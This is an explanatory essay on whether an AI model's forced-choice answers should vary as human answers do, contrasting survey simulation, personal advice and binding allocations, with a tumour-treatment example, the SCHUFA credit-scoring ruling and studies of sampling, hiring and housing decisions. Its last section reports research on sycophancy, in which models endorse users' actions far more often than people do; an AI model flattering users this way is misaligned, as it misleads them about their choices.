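# When an AI model's forced choices should vary as human choices do: advice versus binding allocation

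## What it means to match the spread of human answers

A forced-choice question requires the respondent to pick one of a fixed set of options. When no answer is plainly correct, people divide, and a survey can measure the split, such as 55 percent for one option and 45 percent for the other. A large language model, which produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and then selecting one, must also pick an option. Developers can try to make it pick each option as often as people do. This is spread-matching, which the research literature calls distributional pluralism.

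Suppose a man of 78 has a slow-growing tumour. In his country, 55 percent of adults think surgeons should operate now, and 45 percent think doctors should monitor the tumour and operate only if it grows. Three different users might put the same question to a model. A polling firm might ask it many times, to estimate what the public will say before paying for interviews. The firm wants the model to answer "monitor" about 45 times in every 100. An official in a public health service, who must approve or refuse payment for the operation, might ask the model and act on its answer. If the answers vary in the same way for the official, two men with identical files can get opposite decisions. The patient himself might ask for advice, which he is free to ignore. It is less obvious whether he should want the answers to vary in this way.

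### The definition

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe three ways a model can account for human disagreement. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers, which they call Overton pluralism. It can answer faithfully from a specified perspective, which they call steerable pluralism. The third way is spread-matching, in which the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen group of people, called the reference population, is.

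Write H(y) for the share of the reference population that picks option y, and M(y) for the probability that the model picks it. Spread-matching then requires

M(y) = H(y) for every option y.

For the tumour question, the model must favour operating with probability 0.55 and monitoring with probability 0.45. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) keep this condition in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, but they change "equals" to "approximately equals" and add the reference group to the formula. Both changes are sensible, because the human shares are estimated from samples and a claim to have matched "people" means little unless it specifies which people.

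The condition concerns frequencies, so no single answer can meet or violate it. A patient who hears "monitor" once cannot tell whether the model matches the public, always gives that answer, or tosses a fair coin. Anyone who wants to check has to inspect the model's probabilities or ask the same question many times.

### Measuring the distance

A common yardstick is total variation distance, which takes the gap between model and population on each option, adds up the gaps and halves the total:

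TV = ½ × the sum over all options of |M(y) − H(y)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap at all). Suppose people split 55 to 45 and the model always picks the first option. The gaps on the two options are |1 − 0.55| = 0.45 and |0 − 0.45| = 0.45, and the distance is half their sum, 0.45. A model that always gives the most popular answer has a distance of one minus that answer's share, so it scores worse when people are closely divided than when they mostly agree. With a 90 to 10 split, the same model would score 0.10.

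A model can get a low score without answering as people do. A model that ignored the tumour question and tossed a fair coin would be only 0.05 away from the 55-45 split. In another example, from Wu and Bodhwani, people divide 70-20-10 over three options and the model divides 70-30-0. The distance is only 0.10, even though the model never gives the answer that 10% of people choose.

### Drawing, reporting and giving the majority answer

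If the 55-45 split is known, a model can use it in at least three ways. It can make a draw, picking one option at random with those odds. It can give a reported split, stating how people divide without choosing a side. Or it can give the majority answer every time. The table shows what would happen if 1,000 people asked the tumour question separately.

| What the model does | What 1,000 askers receive | Distance from the human split | Chance that two askers receive the same answer |
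|---|---|---|---|
| Draws | About 550 "operate", about 450 "monitor" | 0 in the long run | 50.5% |
| Reports the split | 1,000 statements that people divide 55 to 45 | 0, if the stated figures are right | 100% |
| Gives the majority answer | 1,000 "operate" | 0.45 | 100% |

Strictly, only drawing an answer at random from the human split matches the spread, because reporting the split does not pick an option. But the reported split gives the most information, since readers can use it to find the majority answer or to make a draw with a random-number generator. They can learn almost nothing about the split from a single draw.

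Drawing answers at random in proportion to human views reproduces the spread of those views, but it agrees with individual people less often than always giving the majority answer does. If the public splits 55 to 45, the majority answer matches a randomly chosen person's view 55 percent of the time, while a drawn answer matches it 50.5 percent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²).

Drawing is less sensitive to small survey errors. If the true split is 51 to 49 and a survey reverses it, a model that always gives the majority answer gives every asker the minority answer, while a model that draws in proportion to the survey changes its answer in about two cases out of a hundred.

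### Whether models can draw from a split they can describe

Describing the spread of human answers and producing answers with that spread turn out to be separate abilities. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested five models of that period, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus. They used questions from American and international opinion surveys, and a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read particular books. They obtained each model's distribution in three ways: from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters, from a run of 30 simulated answers, and from percentages it stated directly.

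The stated percentages came closest to the human figures. Opus averaged a total variation distance of 0.226 when it stated percentages and 0.325 when it produced runs of answers. Part of that difference is sampling error, since even 30 answers drawn at random from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. The letter probabilities have no such sampling error, yet they did worse still. GPT-4's were 0.550 from the human figures, while spreading the probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.363. In a separate test, the letter probabilities were wrong even when the researchers told a model exactly how a coin was biased, so ignorance of public opinion cannot be the whole explanation.

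(The same paper lists a majority-answer baseline of 0.712. By the paper's own formula, that would mean that the most popular option averaged under 30 percent support, which is hard to square with the 0.363 for an even spread on questions with a handful of options. It seems safer not to lean on that number.)

These results are for models from 2024, and newer ones have mostly not closed the gap on single draws. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 random values from each of 15 distributions, one value per request. Ten of the 11 failed the statistical test on every distribution. On a 70-30 choice between two outcomes, eight of the models missed by between 0.27 and 0.32, about the error a model would make by always naming the likelier outcome. The errors on that task shrank to 0.16 or less when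 a model wrote all 1,000 values in one response. This may help a polling firm that wants 1,000 simulated respondents at once, but it doesn't help patients, who ask one at a time in separate conversations.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same contrast more strongly. GPT-4o stated 70 and 30 when asked to describe a 70-30 split, but gave the first option in all 200 calls when asked for single draws from it. On 100 American survey questions, the distributions it described were 0.22 from the real ones, compared with 0.46 for answers pooled from simulated respondents.

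Much of the error appears to come from the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, Jang and colleagues measured an average error of 0.236 before that training and 0.442 after its last stage. Sorensen and colleagues had reported early signs of this in 2024, when most of the models they compared moved further from human answer distributions after such training. Raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities before it selects an answer, is not a practical fix. Jang and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would sometimes need a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

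When a model fails to draw an answer at random as told, it doesn't necessarily give the majority answer instead. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick evenly among five moves in a game, and the models' favourites changed when the list was reordered. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three models predict how people in particular countries would answer World Values Survey questions. On 37 percent of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest letter probability, which is the option a model outputs when it always takes its most likely answer. A model may therefore report that most people favour monitoring but answer "operate" when it has to choose, so even an accurate reported split is not evidence of how it will answer a forced-choice question.

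*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models still describe human distributions better than they simulate them, but that models built on behavioural data tend to do the reverse. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reports that training can make a model match human distributions even on new questions from the same domain, though the trained models can lose unrelated abilities, such as creativity, in unpredictable ways. Another approach is to supply the randomness separately. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can convert a random number they are given into a draw with the required odds. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Misaki and Akiba in which the model writes a random string and then derives its choice from it.

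The simplest fix, which Meister and colleagues recommend, is to have the model output the percentages and a conventional random sampler make the draw. Developers can match the spread this way now, but only as accurately as the model's percentages, which need a separate check against human data. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models produced nearly identical population splits from run to run, but that these splits differed systematically from the human survey. The newest models in the drawing tests are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and later ones may do better without a sampler. Either way, the failures in drawing are not a good reason to reject spread-matching, because a few lines of ordinary code get around them.

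### Whose spread, and for what purpose

Even if every model sampled perfectly from the distribution of human answers, harder problems would remain, several of which Sorensen and colleagues concede. Someone must choose the reference population, and they do not claim to know who it should be for a general-purpose chatbot. In the tumour case, the candidates include all adults, men over 70, patients who have lived with the decision, and surgeons. These groups' choices may well be distributed differently, and the formula does not specify which group should count.

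A model can also match the whole population without matching the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two groups of equal size, one favouring an option by 80 to 20 and the other opposing it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' views has a distance of zero from the overall 50-50 split but a distance of 0.6 from each group. Comparing the model with narrower groups would expose the error, but those groups have smaller samples. If the 55-45 figure came from a simple random sample of 300 men over 70, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be nearly six points either way, so either side could be ahead.

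Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. A model that matches a population will produce that population's harmful opinions as often as they occur, unless developers first restrict it to answers that pass some test of reasonableness. Random variation is also undesirable in settings where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They give customer support as an example and do not try to list the others. They recommend matching a population mainly for work that simulates or studies its views, such as piloting a survey.

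Wu and Bodhwani distinguish more generally between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Total variation distance measures success only at the first task. A distance of zero would mean that the polling firm's simulated public divides as the real one does, but it would not give the health official a reason to refuse payment to 45 out of every 100 men with identical files.

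## Survey questions, advice and binding allocations

The polling firm, the patient and the health official can ask a model the tumour question in the same words and get the same answer. Their uses differ in who acts on the answer, who lives with the result, and whether anyone else loses out. These differences give four settings, two of which are hard to separate.

### Four settings

A model can stand in for survey respondents, as in the polling firm's case. The firm decides how to use the totals, and no single answer matters much. If the estimate is badly off, the firm wastes interviews or annoys its client. The error doesn't change who gets an operation unless a government uses the simulated poll to set its surgery budget.

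A model can advise a person on their own affairs, as when the patient asks whether to have the operation. He makes the choice and bears the result. His operation may take up theatre time that another patient wanted, but the hospital's rules, not the model's advice, determine who gets surgery.

A model can advise someone who makes decisions about other people. A recruiter with 80 applications and five interview slots might ask it which applicants to see. The recruiter makes the decision, but it affects the applicants, and each suggestion she accepts leaves one fewer slot for the others.

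A model can also make the decision itself, for example if the health service connects it to the payment system so that payment is automatically blocked when the model answers "monitor", without any official opening the file. Nobody then decides the individual case, because the institution made its choice when it set the system up. The patient bears the result, and on a fixed budget other patients have a stake too, since money spent on him is unavailable for them.

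Advice to the patient is the clearest example of an advisory setting, in which the person asking remains free to decide and the answer by itself changes nobody's entitlements. The polling firm's use is also advisory. Automatic refusal of payment is an allocative setting, in which the answer gives someone a good, a chance or a burden, or withholds it. The recruiter's case is harder to place. She is formally as free as the patient to ignore the model's answer, but it may disadvantage people other than the person asking.

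### Where the word "allocative" comes from

The term comes from research on bias. In a 2017 keynote called "The Trouble with Bias", Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, distinguished allocative harm from representational harm, Gizmodo reported. A system does allocative harm when it withholds an opportunity or a resource from certain groups. It does representational harm through how it portrays groups, for instance when an image search for "chief executive" returns only men. Crawford described allocative harms as immediate and easy to count, and representational harms as slow, diffuse and hard to formalise.

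Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) point out in *Can AI Judge You?* that audits of hiring models often report which groups a model associates with which occupations without showing that these associations change any decision.

An allocative setting is broader than an allocative harm because it requires neither a harm nor a group. A fair lottery for school places allocates them and may wrong nobody. Suppose the health official's model draws its answers at random and refuses one of two men with identical files. The model may treat every ethnic group and age group equally on average, in which case comparing groups would reveal no allocative harm in Crawford's sense. The setting is still allocative, and the refused man may still have a complaint. Conversely, a simulated poll that caricatured the opinions of elderly men could do representational harm without allocating anything.

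### Stakes, finality, rivalry and legal duty

Using "allocative" to mean "important" confuses four features of a decision. Stakes are how much the affected person gains or loses from the decision. Finality is how hard it is to reverse, appeal or retry. Rivalry means that giving a good to one person leaves less of it for others. A legal duty is a rule in law about how the decision-maker must proceed, such as a duty to give reasons.

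None of these distinguishes advisory settings from allocative ones. The patient's choice about his own surgery has very high stakes and can't be undone, yet the setting is advisory. A town council that hands out £50 grants for bicycle repairs is allocating, even though the stakes are small and it corrects its mistakes by paying late or asking for the money back.

The features also vary independently. Unemployment benefit can determine whether a family is able to pay its rent, but where the law entitles everyone who qualifies, paying one claimant does not leave less for another. When a club raffles its one spare concert ticket, only one person can have it and the result is final once the concert is over, but the losers miss only an evening out.

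A council and a private charity could run identical grant schemes under different legal duties. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains that governments must often have a rational basis for their decisions, while private companies have no general obligation to. The chapter adds that people would not tolerate an employer or lender who decided by flipping a coin, even if the law allowed it. So an institution may still owe applicants something when it has no legal duty to them.

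### The border between recommending and deciding

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, thought that it was only giving advice. It calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends it to clients such as banks. One lender turned down a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

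The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which had to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21, the court held that the article applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

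The judges read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal, and the judges relied on this finding to establish the effect on the applicant. They concluded that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

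They also had a practical concern that, if scoring were only a preparatory step, a refused applicant could get no explanation. The agency would not owe the explanation that the law requires for automated decisions, and the bank, which might owe one, would generally not have the information. Under the ruling, EU law prohibits this kind of scoring unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

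According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the holding covers only credit scores that clients treat as determining, and the German court must decide whether national law contains a valid exception. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal analysis website, observed that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. It seems to follow that if SCHUFA sent the same number in the same format to a bank that gave it little weight, SCHUFA would not be making a decision.

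The judgment has some gaps as a general test. The judges gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes determining. The finding they relied on also covers only insufficient scores, so a score might determine who is refused a loan but not who gets one. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not prove influence, because a bank that examined every application from scratch might refuse nearly all the same people over the same missed payments. The German court had found that lenders draw strongly on the score, so the judges did not need to distinguish influence from independent agreement. Doing so requires changing the recommendation while keeping the applicants the same.

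### How far people follow a recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues did this for hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They recruited 575 people in the United States, 528 of whom gave usable data. The study covered 16 occupations, half high-status and half low-status. For each job they saw, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so every usable answer favored one group over the other.

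Participants first chose without AI. They then saw recommendations that the researchers had designed to be neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers set the moderate bias to match the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates. After exclusions, they analysed 1,526 choices.

| Recommendations shown | Majority-White picks, high-status jobs | Majority-White picks, low-status jobs |
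|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favouring the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the simulated AI was moderately biased, people chose White candidates at rates that were not significantly different from the AI's. The difference was detectable only when the AI was completely one-sided, and it was small even then.

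Participants' opinions of the advice poorly predicted whether they followed it. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6 percent less likely to prefer White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only the other group. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 percent when one-sided recommendations matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49.3 percent when they contradicted them. A recruiter's statement that she treats the AI's output as one input among many is therefore weak evidence that she does.

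The setting made it easy to follow the AI's recommendations, because the qualified candidates were matched in quality and no real applicant lost an interview. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers dropped the trials in which participants picked that person, so the experiment doesn't show that people would follow a recommendation to hire someone who cannot do the job. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience did not noticeably change the results.

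Spread-matching, however, matters most when human opinion is divided, for example 55 to 45, which is close to the case of evenly matched candidates. On such questions a person has little reason of her own to overrule the model, so a recommendation is likely to influence her more the closer the question is.

Recruiters may also get fewer chances to overrule a model than their formal authority suggests. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review, so recommending looks much more common than deciding. But Roy and colleagues note that screening can influence which applications get attention before that review begins. If a recruiter opens only the files at the top of a ranked list, the ranking has in effect rejected the other applicants.

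Outputs can also change choices without recommending anything. In *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022), Kube, Das and colleagues asked 458 members of the public, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between pairs of homeless households. One household in each pair would get transitional housing, which lasts longer and comes with support, and the other would go to an emergency shelter. Some participants saw only a description of each household. The others also saw whether its risk of returning to homelessness within two years was low, medium or high under each kind of help. In each pair, helping the more vulnerable household conflicted with helping the one likely to do better in the housing.

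A final task classified participants by the aim they favoured when given only risk predictions. Of the 35 people who had seen no predictions earlier in the experiment, 12 favoured the better outcome, compared with 82 of the 126 who had seen them. Seeing the predictions appears to have changed what some people were trying to achieve, although the predictions did not tell them whom to choose.

The scores also pushed people apart. Over ten pairs, participants who saw only descriptions picked the household with the better predicted outcome about four times, whichever aim they later favoured. With the scores in front of them, the outcome-minded did so 6.8 times and the vulnerability-minded 2.7 times. Weighting these averages by the size of each group, the overall figure rose only from about 4.3 to 5.3. An auditor who looked at the average alone would miss most of the change, because the two groups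 used the same scores for opposite purposes. (The gap may overstate the effect on any one person, since Kube and colleagues sorted people into groups after the scores had already influenced some of them.)

How much this would matter in a real housing office depends on how often the aims conflict. Kube and colleagues drew random pairs of households from their data and found that the two aims conflicted in 1.5 percent of pairs when risk was expressed in three levels, and in 33.5 percent when it was expressed as exact probabilities. With exact probabilities and five households competing for one place, the figure was 63.1 percent.

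Professionals may resist recommendations more than the public does. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Street-Level AI* that official scoring systems for homelessness services often inform caseworkers' decisions without determining them. The scores were not very good at predicting which households caseworkers helped, though they did better than the language-model rankings tested in the same study. This is some evidence that not every official follows the score, and that how closely officials follow recommendations depends on the office.

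### The label or the outcome

An output can be classed as advisory by its label or by its effect. By the first test, it is advice if the provider calls it a recommendation and a person signs the decision. The second test is how closely the outcome follows the output. After SCHUFA and the hiring experiment, the label looks hard to defend as a description of what happens to applicants. It is still useful because staff can learn from it that they are allowed to disagree, and because a provider can control its wording but not how much weight clients give to its product. SCHUFA could fairly complain that its legal position now depends on the habits of banks, but the person refused a loan also bears the consequences of those habits and has even less control over them.

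The outcome test can be made fairly exact by taking the chance that a person gets the good when the model favours them and subtracting the chance that the same person gets it when the model does not favour them. The difference is 0 if everyone ignores the output and 1 if the output directly controls the payment system. For high-status jobs in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the equivalent gap between the two completely one-sided conditions is 0.904 − 0.093, or about 0.81. The measure should compare people with the same aims, because otherwise opposite reactions like those in the housing study could cancel out.

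The size of this gap determines how much spread-matching matters when a human stands between the model and the person affected. Suppose the health official approves payment 90 percent of the time when the model says "operate" and 10 percent of the time when it says "monitor", and her departures from its answer are independent across files. If the model randomly answers "operate" 55 percent of the time and "monitor" 45 percent, she approves 54 percent of files, and two identical files get opposite decisions about 50 percent of the time. If the model always gives the majority answer, "operate", she approves 90 percent of files, and identical files get opposite decisions 18 percent of the time. If she instead approves 60 percent of the time after "operate" and 40 percent after "monitor", identical files get opposite decisions about 50 percent of the time when the model randomizes and 48 percent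 when it doesn't, because most of the inconsistency comes from her.

A high score on this measure does not by itself make a use allocative. A patient who always does what the model tells him would score 1, but the setting is still advisory because he is free to stop. His deference may be unwise, but the consequences fall only on him. The outcome test applies where one person uses the answer to decide what another person gets. There, an output is advisory only to the extent that the decision would have been the same without it. An institution can estimate this by having staff record their own judgment on a sample of cases before they see the model's answer, and then counting how often they change their minds.

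That estimate can go out of date. An official who checks every answer in her first month may approve them unread by her sixth. The model's use will then have moved from recommending towards deciding, even though the model and its label are unchanged. The developer is in a worse position to judge the use than the institution, because the wording of the tumour question doesn't show which of the three users is asking. A model trained to draw its answer to that question would do so for all three.

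## Whether survey answers and advice should vary as people's answers do

The polling firm is estimating how the public divides on the tumour question, so it needs the model's answers to vary as people's answers do. A model that always gives the majority answer yields an estimate of 100 to 0, whether the firm asks it 1,000 times or 10,000. It yields the same estimate on a question where 95 percent of people agree, so the firm can't tell which of its questions are controversial.

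However, the firm needs the share of people who would give each answer, and drawing answers is only one way to get it. A thousand perfect draws from a 55-45 split have a margin of error of about three points, which the model can avoid by stating the percentage directly. Draws become necessary when each simulated person must then do something else, such as answer a follow-up question or argue with other simulated people. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. Five used models to generate artificial data, such as film reviews, and too much sameness in that data was a serious problem. Those building complex systems for end users instead regarded randomness as a liability.

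### The argument from scale

The patient wants help with one decision. The argument for giving him a varying answer starts from the number of other people who are asking the same thing. It has four premises:

1. On some questions, well-informed people divide and neither side is mistaken.
2. A model that always gives the same answer to such a question pushes everyone who asks it in the same direction.
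3. It is bad to push everyone in the same direction on such a question.
4. Answering in proportion to human opinion avoids the push, and no other kind of answer avoids it at a lower cost.

If all four are true, a model should draw its advice from the human split.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, raise the worry in the first three premises but do not draw the conclusion. They write that they are not arguing for sampling advice from the population, and that the ideal behaviour when people disagree is an open question. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, have the same worry about medical advice and discuss other remedies, such as consulting several models. The full argument goes further than either group does, but it is still worth considering because readers could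 easily take the groups' measurements as proof that models ought to vary.

### How consistent the models are

Chandak and colleagues built a test called VALUEPRISM from 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, a very premature baby on a ventilator has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want everything done, while several clinicians think the treatment has become disproportionate. The doctor must either place a new line and continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube and keep the baby comfortable. Twenty-five American physicians answered each case once, and 12 models answered each case ten times.

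The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the answers picks the first option, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, the value for an 18-7 split among 25 people. For 11 of the 12 models the median was zero. Ten queries per case may sound too few to establish this, but a model that really drew from an 18-7 split would give ten identical answers only about 4 percent of the time.

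The models' answers also didn't vary more on the cases where the physicians disagreed more. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' entropy averaged −0.005 and was at most 0.29 for any model.

The instruction to choose one option doesn't seem to explain the consistency. When Chandak and colleagues removed it for ten of the models, about 99 percent of responses still recommended one of the two options, and the median entropy stayed at zero. Newer models may be even more consistent. GPT-5.2 gave at least nine matching answers out of ten in 80 percent of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tested in July 2026, did so in 92 percent. Between the two versions, the usual recommendation changed in 6 of the 50 cases, so an update can reverse the advice for all of a model's users at once.

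The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and the researchers chose the dilemmas because they were balanced. The 0.855 therefore can't be used to estimate how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in everyday advice. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 short dilemmas, such as whether a manager who is frightened of layoffs should admit it to an equally frightened team. Ten people chose the better action in each dilemma, and 25 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each 20 times. Where the people split about evenly, a model still chose its more common action in over 91 percent of its answers on average.

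With only ten raters, some of the dilemmas that looked evenly contested probably weren't. Ten people drawn from a population that divides 70 to 30 will split 5-5 about one time in ten. This sampling error is too small to account for the 91 percent.

### What a divided survey shows

Some questions surely have no single right answer, but a divided survey doesn't show which ones. Adults may split 55 to 45 on the tumour because they weigh the risks of surgery differently, or because many of them don't know how slowly such tumours grow. In the second case, better information would change the split, and a model that reproduced the original split would be passing on people's ignorance.

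The construction of VALUEPRISM suggests how hard it is to tell value conflicts from questions that have a right answer. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, and an automated process screened them for a real conflict of values. Physicians then reviewed 110 of the cases that passed and rejected 60, often because the choice depended mainly on clinical evidence. A model that answers millions of unscreened questions therefore can't safely treat every split in people's answers as a disagreement with no right answer.

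A question with no generally right answer can also have a right answer for the person asking. For example, a man who fears surgery more than an earlier death has a good reason to choose monitoring, whatever share of the public would choose it.

### Whether everyone is pushed the same way

A uniform answer matters only if people act on it. In the best-known experiment on this, from the early days of ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*) first found that the chatbot argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five. They then showed 767 Americans one of these answers before asking them to judge such a dilemma. People's judgments moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80 percent said they would have judged the same way without it.

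The inconsistency in that experiment now seems outdated, since the models in the two 2026 studies rarely contradict themselves (though on different dilemmas). The advice's influence on people matters more to the argument from scale, and it supports both sides. If people follow advice without noticing, a consistent model can push a whole population in one direction. But the 2023 participants in effect received a random answer, and which way they moved depended on which answer they got.

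The push would be weaker if different models gave different advice, because users are spread across several models. The two recent studies seem to disagree about whether models do differ. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models and found that, even on the most divisive dilemmas, at least 83 percent on average favoured the same action. Chandak and colleagues used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness. On that measure, the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did.

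Both findings could be right, since models that weigh values differently may still pick the same option, and the dilemmas were of different kinds. The 83 percent is more relevant because it measures the advice itself. The estimated weights also depend on how the options are labelled. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models. A person who asks a second chatbot about a social dilemma will probably get the same advice.

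### Who gains from a balanced population

When a model pushes everyone towards the same choice, the harm is mostly collective. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which doctors' beliefs about treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did. They suggest that a model that always leaned towards intervention could raise the use and cost of care, although they didn't measure this. Uniform advice also risks misadvising everyone at once. If operating and monitoring are equally likely to turn out to be the better policy for such tumours, giving every patient the same advice misadvises all of them or none, while choosing at random with even odds is certain to misadvise half. Each patient has a 50 percent chance of bad advice either way, but a health minister has a reason to prefer the random choice.

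When patients differ in what suits them, a draw can leave individuals worse off. Suppose 1,000 undecided men do whatever the model tells them. Given what each man cares about, surgery would suit 550 of them and monitoring would suit 450. (The public's split need not match what suits patients, but assume that it does.)

| How the model advises | Men who have surgery | Men who get the option that doesn't suit them |
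|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 1,000 | 450 |
| Draws from the 55-45 split | About 550 | About 495 |
| Fits its advice to each man, and misreads one in five | About 530 | About 200 |

Drawing sends the right number of men to surgery, but 45 percent of them are the wrong men. The total is right only because the errors in one direction cancel those in the other. This is the main weakness of the argument from scale. The problem for the population is real, but drawing solves it by giving individuals slightly worse advice than the majority answer would.

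Fitting the advice to each man keeps the total almost as balanced and makes far fewer mistakes. On these figures, it does better than giving every man the majority answer as long as the model misreads fewer than 45 percent of the men.

### What a single user sees

The balance created by drawing is invisible to the people it is supposed to help, since each of them sees only one answer.

On more lopsided questions, a spread-matching model gives some users a view that few people hold. If people divide 95 to 5 and a million users ask, 50,000 of them get the minority answer. In the dilemma about the frightened manager, 90 percent of the raters' judgments favoured hiding the fear, so a spread-matching model would tell one manager in ten to admit it. Taubenfeld and colleagues treat a model that leans against such a strong consensus as departing from a clear social norm, and they found that even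 some frontier models do so in 15 to 20 percent of high-consensus cases. Matching the spread would not remove these departures, because the model would then go against the consensus in every case as often as people dissent from it.

Reif and colleagues cite two earlier findings. People writing instructions for a model tended to overgeneralise from one response. Seeing only one response also encouraged undue trust, whereas seeing several helped people understand that the output was partly random. Showing the same user several answers would therefore partly fix the problem. Five draws from a 55-45 split include both options 93 percent of the time. But an interface that shows five answers side by side reports a rough split to the user instead of giving him a single draw.

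### Asking again until the answer pleases

A user who dislikes a drawn answer can simply ask again. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, offer a simple way to model this. Their imaginary user asks for another answer with probability 0.8 after each one, and otherwise stops. They meant it as a way to reward variety in open requests, such as jokes and recommendations, where a second answer is useful because it differs from the first. (The models they tested are now old. Several of the leading ones gave fewer than three distinct answers in ten tries, and most were less varied than eight people from a single institution.)

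The same model of behaviour has a less welcome result for advice. Suppose the patient hopes to hear "monitor" and stops as soon as he does. On the first try his chance is 45 percent. If he asks again with probability 0.8 after each unwelcome answer, his chance of eventually hearing it is

0.45 / (1 − 0.55 × 0.8) ≈ 0.80.

For a man who hopes to hear "operate", the figure is 86 percent. The 0.8 is an assumption, and nobody has measured how persistent patients are. But if they are at all persistent, an adviser whose answers vary as people's do will eventually tell most of them what they wanted to hear, and each can truthfully say the model recommended it.

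People can still ask a consistent model for a different view. Zhang and colleagues found that requesting a different answer produced more variety than repeating the question. A patient who makes that request knows that he has asked for an alternative. If the model samples its answers and he simply repeats his question, he may mistake the second response for a correction of the first.

### Matching the human rate without drawing

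Language models are known to tell users what they want to hear, a fault called sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce it in personal advice, and came close to recommending spread-matching before ruling it out.

Researchers measured how often answers endorsed what the user did, counting only answers that clearly took a side. On general advice questions, about 50 percent of human responses endorsed the user's actions, compared with 83 percent of responses from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers had the model identify the other people affected by each situation and judge which responses each of them could accept. After they trained it to prefer responses that everyone involved could accept, its endorsement rate fell to 49 percent.

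A model that tossed a coin would also score about 50 percent, as the researchers realised. They call such arbitrary decision-making "extremely undesirable", and they ran a test to show that their model was not doing it. They put 250 questions from each of their datasets to the trained model ten times. On general advice, two answers to the same question agreed with probability 0.886, compared with 0.513 for answers to different questions. A simulated coin-tosser scored 0.677 for the same question. (That is above 0.5 because the calculation counts only answers that take a side, apparently about three per question, and small samples make agreement look higher. The trained model's 0.886 must be somewhat inflated too.)

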